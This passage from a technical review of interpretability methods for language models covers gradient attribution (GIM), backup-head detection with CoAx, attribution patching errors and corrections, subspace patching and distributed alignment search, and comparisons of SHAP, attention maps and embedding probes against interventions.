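3. Where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, GIM halves the gradient. Suppose a query is $4x$, a key is $5x$ and $x=3$. Their product is 180, so setting $x$ to zero removes 180. The gradient is 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key.

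They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections between components, and the benchmark tests how well circuits built from the top-ranked connections perform the task. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful connections may outperform the full model. The table compares GIM with three other methods: edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect; a version that averages gradients over several inputs between the original and a counterfactual; and exact patching of each connection.

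| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Average of all 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| With averaged gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | not available |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |

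Exact patching requires a separate run for every connection, so scores exist for only three of the tests. It measures each connection's true individual effect, yet on Qwen-2.5 it did far worse than GIM, so better estimates of individual effects would not have closed that gap.

GIM did only about as well as the version with averaged gradients on the benchmark's other score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. That score ranks connections by the size of their effects, regardless of sign, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones.

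There is also little evidence that GIM works because it corrects the softmax. Edin and colleagues switched off each of the three changes in turn, but only when scoring input tokens, because doing the same for circuits required too much computation. Among other things, they measured how much the model's confidence dropped after they removed the highest-scoring tokens. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-no questions, the drop was 0.69 with the full method and 0.68 without the softmax change, but 0.36 without the normalization change and 0.45 without the halving. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B on a fact-checking task, leaving out the softmax change improved the result from 0.51 to 0.62.

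The softmax change also assumes that whatever disturbs one attention score disturbs the redundant ones too. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive. If a disturbance reaches only one score, that score's individual effect is the right thing to estimate, and GIM overstates it.

### Removing the main circuit first

Measuring one head at a time in the intact model can miss a backup head. Suppose head A adds 3 to a logit difference, head B adds 3 only when A's contribution is missing, and head C never adds anything. Removing any one of the three leaves the output unchanged. Gong and colleagues prove that in some such cases B and C also have the same activations and gradients, so no score based on these measurements of the intact model can tell them apart. But if A is removed first, removing B lowers the logit difference by 3, while removing C still has no effect.

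Their method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, applies this test to every head outside a main set $\mathcal S$ that the researcher already knows. For each candidate $u$, it measures the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model and the effect of removing it once $\mathcal S$ is gone. The score is the growth in that effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal S)=\mathcal E(\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal S})-\mathcal E(\delta z_u)$$

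$\delta z_u$ holds the changes in all the logits when only $u$ is removed, and $\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal S}$ holds the further changes when $u$ is removed after $\mathcal S$. The function $\mathcal E$ takes the variance of these changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and averages it over prompts. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. With 141 candidate heads, the method evaluates the model 284 times, twice for reference and twice for each candidate.

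On GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and tested whether CoAx ranked the eight documented backups above the other heads. Its AUROC was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score that uses only the intact model and 0.758 for the effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the original effect. A measure of which heads are active together, computed without removing the name movers, came close at 0.93, but removing its top eight heads along with the name movers was a poorer match for removing the documented backups. Gong and colleagues also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage at similar depth. When they removed the 16 best matches, one set at a time, in place of the name movers, CoAx's AUROC averaged only 0.40, so the backups don't simply respond to any damage of that size. Normalization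 doesn't explain the result either, because holding its divisors fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983.

An AUROC of 0.941 still leaves many false alarms when only eight of 141 heads count as correct. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.557, against 0.098 for the attribution score with an AUROC of 0.665. Some of the false alarms may be real backups that the original list missed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups instead.

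A circuit should respond to damage as the full model does. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from each and compared how far the logit difference fell. The two falls differed by 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding CoAx's eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. But choosing heads only by their effect after the removal reduced it to 0.18, so this test doesn't support choosing them by how much their effect grows.

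Evidence from elsewhere is more modest. CoAx scores correlated positively with independently measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, heads selected with CoAx were better additions to a circuit than random heads, and in five of them they also beat the model's next most obvious candidates.

CoAx can only find backups for a main set that someone has already identified. It can also miss backups that can replace each other, because it removes one candidate at a time. If two backups can each replace the name movers, removing only one of them changes nothing.

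### Attribution patching

Most of the measurements so far have been exact, with a separate run for each change, which is impractical in a large model. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so patching each neuron separately takes about 600,000 runs for a single prompt. Researchers therefore usually screen components with attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, and run exact patches only on a short list.

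Let $M(a)$ be the measure of the output, such as a logit difference, as a function of one component's activation $a$. Replacing $a$ with $a+\delta$ changes the measure by $\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a)$. Attribution patching estimates this change from the slope at $a$, which is the first-order term of a Taylor series:

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_aM\cdot\delta$$

Two forward passes give the activations on the two prompts, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components. Multiplying each component's gradient by the difference between its two activations gives an estimate of the effect of changing it, for every head and neuron in the model. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly between the two activations.

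Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse what happens when it doesn't. The error has a quadratic part and a remainder:

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to $a$. The remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of the size of $\delta$, so for small changes the quadratic part dominates. They use its size relative to the estimate as a reliability score:

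$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score near 0 means that curvature hardly matters, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

Suppose a response flattens out as $M(a)=1-e^{-a}$, and we patch $a$ from 0 to 1. The true effect is 0.63, but attribution patching estimates 1 because the slope at 0 is 1. The second derivative at 0 is $-1$, which gives a reliability score of 0.5 and a corrected estimate of $1-0.5=0.5$. If we split the patch into two half-steps and correct each from its own starting point, the total is 0.60. In general, splitting a patch into $K$ steps reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

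Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, so a neuron's activation function is not enough to compute this curvature. Zhang and Wang compared the patched component's local curvature with the curvature of the whole path to the output in three model families. The whole path's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). Correcting estimates with the local value produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

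In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, flagging those with scores above 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of the flagged ones had errors that large.

The correction adds $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate. It requires only the product $H\delta$, not the full Hessian, and differentiating the gradient once more gives that product. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects across heads. For the factual prompts, Zhang and Wang replaced one token with a random one.

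| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 89.5 |

The correction works well on indirect object identification (IOI) when it takes several steps. On Pythia-410M, a single step increased the error because the patches were too large for a quadratic approximation. On factual prompts, most of the error remained after five steps.

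A better estimate can change which heads a researcher investigates. GPT-2's head L4H11, which helps detect the repeated name in IOI, has the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 indicated a problem with the estimate, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang count one backward pass per head for attribution patching, two for the one-step correction and ten for the five-step version. On models with 8 billion parameters or more, the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with about 25 GPU-days for Integrated Gradients. Correcting only components with reliability scores above 0.1 kept 97 percent of the gain with 28 percent of the compute.

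But each head's correction needs its own Hessian-vector product, whereas attribution patching gets its estimates for all heads from one backward pass. Each product takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact patch of the same head takes one forward pass. For a head that the reliability score has already flagged, running the exact patch seems more accurate and less compute-intensive.

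A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), patches a few components exactly and uses the errors to correct the other estimates. On a single prompt, the errors often have the same sign. The method therefore patches a representative sample, takes the median error and adds it to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

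With 256 exact patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, shifting the estimates by the error measured in a sample lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the estimates by the median error of the largest ones instead, the result was worse than no shift in eight of nine settings.

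A head's errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so its average error on some prompts can be used to correct its average estimate on others. This correction removed 75 to 79 percent of the error in average effects for factual prompts, but increased the error by 52 percent for IOI on Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the method had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large.

### An exact effect can answer the wrong question

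In Zhang and Wang's comparison, GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, yet it found better circuits on the benchmark. These results are compatible because Zhang and Wang scored each method against the effect of patching one head alone, whereas GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing redundant parts together.

A small formula separates the two problems. Let the output be $M(a,b)=a+b-ab$. When both components are active, at $a=b=1$, the output is 1, and either component alone is enough to produce it. The slope with respect to $a$ is $1-b=0$, so attribution patching estimates that removing $a$ has no effect. The estimate is exact, because $M(0,1)=1$. The second derivative with respect to $a$ is also 0, so the reliability score detects no problem and the correction changes nothing. Yet removing both components lowers the output from 1 to 0. The missing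 effect is in the cross term $-ab$, which changing $a$ alone can't reveal.

Estimation error is the gap between $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta$ for one component, and exact patching eliminates it. But self-repair can leave $\Delta$ itself close to zero for a component that the model was using, and exact patching then accurately measures that near-zero effect. Both problems can occur with attention scores. If an earlier component shapes the key at one of two redundant positions, the true effect of patching that key is close to zero. If it shapes the query, an exact patch can change both scores at once and have a large effect, but the gradient estimate is close to zero because it adds two near-zero slopes.

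Vaidvanathan and colleagues show how much the question matters even without approximation. They compared two exact measurements: restoring a head's clean output in a corrupted run, and corrupting its output in a clean run. The difference between them is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

$$\text{INT}=Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{restored})-Y(\text{corrupted head})+Y(\text{corrupted})$$

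Each $Y$ is the logit difference in one of four runs: the clean run, the corrupted run with the head restored, the clean run with the head corrupted, and the fully corrupted run. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, restoring the name mover L9H9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, the most of any head. But L9H9 is largely dispensable when the rest of the model is intact, since corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. The interaction is therefore $-2.28$.

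Nine earlier heads, which help later heads detect the repeated name, showed the reverse pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when the researchers corrupted them, but only one did when the researchers restored them. Restoring one of these heads can't help while the later heads lack the other information they need.

The two rankings agree closely when the prompts are very similar. On subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On IOI with corrupted prompts that contain no repeated name, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Switching between similar prompts changes the activations only slightly, so components interact little.

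Adding up the individual effects of components doesn't predict their combined effect. The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched those 26 with activations from the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they patched all 144, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads support the right answer while the circuit works, so patching them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Patching them when the circuit is already patched raises it by 1.08.

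Only joint interventions can measure such effects, but the number of possible interventions grows too fast to run them all. For one prompt in GPT-2 small, patching every head separately takes 144 runs. Patching all pairs takes 10,296 runs, all triples 487,344, and all possible sets about $2\times10^{43}$. The neurons of Gemma-2-9B form about 181 billion pairs. Zhang and Wang's second derivatives could estimate the pairwise effects, but by their count the computation also grows with the square of the number of components. The estimates would still leave out larger groups.

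Researchers therefore have to choose which joint interventions to run. CoAx removes one chosen group of heads and tests every other head without it. With the three name movers removed, the change in a candidate head's effect on the logits is the sum of seven interactions: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. CoAx measures that sum without running the seven combinations, but the sum doesn't show which interactions are responsible.

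## How patching a direction can create an effect

The patches in the last two sections mostly replaced whole components. When representations are distributed, this swaps many features at once, and replacing a single neuron would swap only a small part of each feature. To test a single feature, researchers replace only the part of the activation that lies along that feature's direction. This method, called subspace patching, can change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

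Let $h$ be the activation on the prompt we want to change, $h'$ the activation at the same place on another prompt, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v$$

The patched vector matches $h'$ along $v$ and keeps the values of $h$ in every direction perpendicular to $v$. To patch a larger subspace, we do the same for each of several mutually perpendicular directions.

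The direction can come from a probe, but researchers often learn it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find directions that, when patched, produce the answer expected for the feature's new value. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), for example, first patched whole vectors to choose a token position, then trained a subspace there to flip the model's judgement between "metaphor" and "literal". The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patches that produce the intended answer. Because DAS selects directions for their effect, a large effect is weaker evidence than it would be for a direction chosen another way.

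### A network with three hidden units

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a network small enough to calculate by hand. The network multiplies an input $x$ by the weights $(1,0,1)$ to get three hidden units, $(x,0,x)$. It then takes their dot product with the weights $(0,2,1)$, so the output is $0\cdot x+2\cdot0+1\cdot x=x$.

The first unit varies with the input but has no outgoing connection, so it is disconnected. The second has an outgoing weight of 2 but is always zero, so it is dormant. The output comes entirely from the third unit.

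Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the sum of the first two units, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The projections onto $v$ are $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,v=(2,2,0)$ to the hidden units. They become $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\cdot2+1\cdot1=5$, the same as if we had patched the third unit.

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
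| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Difference of the first two | (3, -2, 1) | -3 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching either of the first two units alone doesn't change the output. Patching the direction given by their sum does, because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the second is connected to the output. The patch uses the difference in the first unit to set the second to 2, a value that no input to this network would produce.

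We could also say that the layer contains two real representations of the input that normally cancel, since the sum direction raises the output by 4 and the difference direction lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the sum direction can take over the third unit's role. They argue that the choice of axes is less arbitrary in a transformer, where attention heads and MLPs are separate components that tend to have different functions.

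### The same effect in GPT-2

The MLPs of a transformer have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ compresses them into 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the output. If $v$ combines a disconnected and a dormant direction equally, the MLP's output after the patch is

$$W_{\text{out}}h_{\text{patched}}=W_{\text{out}}h+\tfrac12\,\big(v_{\text{disconnected}}\cdot(h'-h)\big)\,W_{\text{out}}v_{\text{dormant}}$$

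Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the IOI task, where the model must end a sentence with the name that appears only once. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names in the first sentence, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". In the circuit Wang and colleagues described, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

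The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested both directions on names and sentence templates that they hadn't used in training. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A drop of more than 100 percent means that the preference reverses on average.

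| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Interchange accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | -8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its connected part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its disconnected part only | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

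Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the corresponding test.

In a further control, Makelov and colleagues used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real MLP's. They trained a direction in the random MLP, patched it, and added the resulting change in output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching the original direction did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect must come from the MLP's position between the heads that write the signal and those that read it.

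The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along a single direction of the MLP's neurons. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001 every time. So an edit can succeed by creating a new causal path through an MLP that never stored the fact.

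### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about distributed representations. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. They show that the removal test rejects even the third unit of the small network. The connected part of its direction is $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and patching along this vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

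That calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, although the patching formula requires length 1. Rescaling the vector removes the loss and makes the output 5, whereas Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. But after rescaling, the sum of the first two units also passes the test, because the network has a single output and every connected part points along $(0,2,1)$. Without rescaling, the sum direction keeps 40 percent of its effect and the third unit keeps 20 percent. Neither version of the test can separate the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't define an illusion. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part can point anywhere in 768 dimensions.

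Their second objection is that an interchange accuracy of 4.2 percent means the search found nothing. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7 percent cuts the odds for the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues also found an interchange accuracy of 0 for each individual head in layer 8, including two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the position signal, so low accuracy for one component is poor evidence that it contributes nothing.

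Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Patching such a direction may only produce the other prompt's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the IOI results, which came from held-out prompts.

Neither side claims that the MLP normally carries much of the position signal. They disagree about the value of an effect that appears only under patching. Wu and colleagues would read a well-substantiated case as "evidence of latent causal structure", which could matter to someone who wants to steer or edit the model. The random-weights control favours Makelov and colleagues when the goal is to explain why the model chose "Mary", because a patch that works just as well in an untrained MLP gives no evidence about what the trained one did.

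### How the training objective inflates effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, asked more generally why a learned direction often changes the output more than the whole activation that contains it. Let $\Delta=h'-h$ be the difference between the two activations, and $w$ the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation. If the output responds linearly, patching along a unit vector $d$ has the effect

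$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number. The largest possible effect from one direction is $\tfrac12(w\cdot\Delta+\lVert w\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert)$, which comes from patching the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$.

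In the three-unit network, patching all three units raises the output by 4, to 5, which is the output for the input we patched from. Patching the single direction with the largest effect raises it by 8.3, to 9.3. A search for the largest effect would therefore find this direction instead of the third unit.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the excess in real models, using 90 tasks from published sources and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They compared patching each learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire residual stream vector at the same place and requires no training. They started with the last position after the last layer, where whole-state patching reproduces the other prompt's output exactly.

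DAS trained with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the other prompt's answer, had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When training started from the same initial directions but penalized the squared distance from the whole-state effect, the learned effects were a median of 3.0 percent away from it.

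For tasks with two possible answers, $w$ and the average $\Delta$ were nearly perpendicular, with a median angle of 79.7 degrees. With that angle between them, the formula gives the best direction 3.3 times the effect of patching the whole state, so an objective that rewards larger effects can find a direction that far exceeds the whole state's effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 78 tasks inside the six smallest models. One pair of prompts for Qwen2.5-0.5B was a film review containing "I cherished it" and a version with the opposite sentiment. Patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9 percent of the effect of switching the whole prompt, while patching only the DAS direction produced 86 percent. When they held all later attention weights at their original values, the DAS effect fell to 9 percent, so the direction had worked mainly by changing attention.

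Across all the maps, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places it had an effect even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of switching the prompt. When the researchers trained the directions to match the local whole-state effect, the excess largely disappeared. The new objective partly guarantees this result, but the result still confirms that the objective can set the size of a learned effect, and when it does, the effect doesn't measure the place.

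In the number-agreement tasks, DAS had a median effect of 1.20 to 2.14 times the whole-state effect even when the paired prompts differed only in grammatical number. The ratios were almost the same with the original pairs, which also had different nouns. This weakens the objection that whole-state patching has a smaller effect because it also transfers features that push the output back, while DAS isolates one feature.

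Like other patches at a single place, the reference can miss information that the model also holds elsewhere. The results inside the network cover only single directions, mostly in models with at most a billion parameters.

### Checks on a patched direction

A learned direction, like any fitted model, needs to be tested on new examples. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained a subspace, covering about half of the activation's dimensions, to transfer the carry between arithmetic problems. On held-out problems, the patch produced the intended answer in only 1.6 percent of cases for one version of the model and 12.5 percent for another. But testing on new examples doesn't remove inflation. On IOI templates that Tanyel and Ayvaz had kept out of training, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in all 13 cases of the two-name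 task.

Papers should therefore report a direction's effect next to the effect of patching the whole component at the same place. This comparison flags the MLP direction in GPT-2 (46.7 percent, against -8 percent for the whole component), but it would miss the sum direction in the three-unit network, because patching that direction has the same effect as patching the whole layer. A larger effect doesn't prove that the direction is wrong, either. The residual stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7 percent against 123.6 percent), yet it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

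Removing the disconnected part is most useful for MLP neurons, where the output matrix determines exactly which directions have no effect. Researchers should state whether they rescaled what remained. In the residual stream after layer 8, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that all later components ignore, so they had to use the name movers' query matrices as a stand-in. They still recommend patching the residual stream, because everything the model has computed at a position passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also argues that its patches are reliable because its subspaces weren't chosen for their effect. The second argument is stronger, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects throughout the residual stream, while untrained directions based on average differences had effects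 close to that of patching the whole state.

The patched value should also fall within the natural spread of activations. It will always look normal along the patched direction, because there it comes from a real run, so checking the connected part is more informative. In the three-unit network, the second unit is 0 for every input and 2 after the patch. In GPT-2's MLP, the disconnected part of the learned direction separated the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part did, as one would expect if the connected part is nearly dormant.

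In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches along average differences all moved activations away from their natural distribution. They consider this harmless when later layers ignore the deviation and harmful when it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, though the judgement also depends on the claim the researcher wants to support. In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding a penalty for unnatural activations to DAS training reduced the deviation without lowering interchange accuracy.

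## What happens when the methods are tested against interventions and each other

SHAP, gradient methods and probes can all score the same internal features, so researchers can intervene on those features and see which method's scores best predict the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with their sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small. They compared the features' scores for a film-review probe with how interventions changed the language model's probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful".

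### SHAP scores and measured effects

They trained two probes, one linear and one a small MLP, on the feature activations at the last token of each sentence. Both classified about three-quarters of new sentences correctly. For the interventions they kept 116 of the 32,768 features, all with a non-zero weight in the linear probe and active in at least 5 percent of sentences.

For the linear probe, the SHAP score of feature $j$ in one sentence is

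$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $x_j$ is the feature's activation and $\mu_j$ is its average activation over 100 background sentences. Integrated Gradients reduces to the same formula, as does gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by $x_j-\mu_j$. The three methods can differ only on the MLP probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. They then steered the model by increasing one feature at a time at the last token, in proportion to its usual activation. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

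| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256* | -0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| MLP | SHAP | 0.279* | -0.157 |
| MLP | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | -0.046 |
| MLP | Gradient × input | 0.197 | -0.031 |
| MLP | Size of first-layer weights | -0.011 | no sign to test |

SHAP was weakly related to the size of the measured effects and unrelated to their direction, while the linear probe's weights showed the opposite pattern. On the MLP probe, SHAP and the gradient methods agreed with one another (pairwise rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) more than with the measured effects. All three methods describe the same probe relative to the same background, so their agreement doesn't show that the language model uses the features they rank highly.

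Sampling noise explains the result for direction more simply than a failure of SHAP does. Averaged over many sentences, the formula gives the probe's weight times the difference between the feature's mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean activation in the 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly noise. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and a test mean of 0.11 scores +0.02 if the background mean happens to be 0.10, and -0.02 if it happens to be 0.12. The probe's weight doesn't depend on the background sample, so its sign stays the same.

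Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. In 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero one at a time and compared the effects with the sentence's own SHAP scores and with the averaged scores. For features active in the sentence, the sentence's own scores had an average correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the effects on the linear probe, against -0.311 for the averaged scores. They conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, which fits the formula. But they used the same averaged scores for all 100 sentences, so any signs that arose by chance were repeated each time and made the gap look more consistent than it was. A correlation of 0.144 is also low.

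Among active features, the averaged scores predicted the size of effects slightly better than the sentence's own scores on the linear probe (0.285 against 0.202) and clearly better on the MLP probe (0.371 against 0.077). An initial comparison seemed to show the sentence's own scores doing far better (0.414 against -0.269), but it included inactive features, and setting those to zero changes nothing.

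### Inserted and deleted words

Low correlations could also mean that the interventions were too crude to detect a good explanation, so Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits with a known effect on sentiment. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to sentences that had none. The model's preference moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of the deletions and 70 percent of the insertions.

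They then tested whether SHAP gave high scores to the features whose activations the edit had changed. Its AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520, barely above chance, for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

The insertion result is less impressive than it looks, because the averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.792. SHAP could therefore have reached this result without capturing anything specific to the sentence. The edits also differed in position, since an inserted word was always close to the last token, where the researchers read the activations, while a deleted word could have been anywhere.

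The study covers one layer of one model with 124 million parameters, one sparse autoencoder and one task. When the researchers used ten random samples of 20 features instead of all 116, no correlation remained significant after correction. SHAP values for a linear probe are exact, so estimation error can't explain the gap on that probe. Apart from the averaging, part of the gap probably reflects a difference between the probe and the language model, which may use the same features differently.

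### Attention maps and embeddings

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Explain't*) tried to learn how language models represent abstraction, for example that a Labradoodle is a dog. They used two common methods, reading attention maps and predicting the properties of words from embeddings, and concluded that both had failed. They didn't test SHAP or causal tracing.

The attention method looks for heads that link related words, such as "Labradoodle" and "dog", and assumes that the vector at each position still represents the original token. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers these vectors had become much less similar to the token embeddings, as expected from context mixing. But a vector can move away from its original embedding and still encode which word it came from. The researchers also shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the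 attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically meaningful. A plausible-looking map is therefore poor evidence. They give no figures for either finding.

The other method resembles a linear probe with many outputs. A regression or small neural network takes a word's input embedding from BERT and predicts properties that people associate with the word. On one list of 541 concepts, the predictions scored 0.25 on a measure of how well the top ten predicted properties match the true ones. The method could score at most 0.27 on this list, a limit the researchers found by predicting the list from itself.

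They then shuffled the properties, keeping only how sparse the list was and the range of its values. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.10 on the first list, from 0.18 to 0.06 on a second, and from 0.74 to 0.30 on a third that used a different measure. These results don't support their claim that the shuffled lists did nearly as well as the real ones. Most of the score depended on the real properties, but the shuffled ones still kept between a third and two-fifths of it, which is a good reason to report such a control, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes.

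In another control, replacing each word's broader category with a random one lowered the score on the first list only from 0.25 to 0.23. Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But they left all the other properties intact, so a large drop was unlikely either way.

### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

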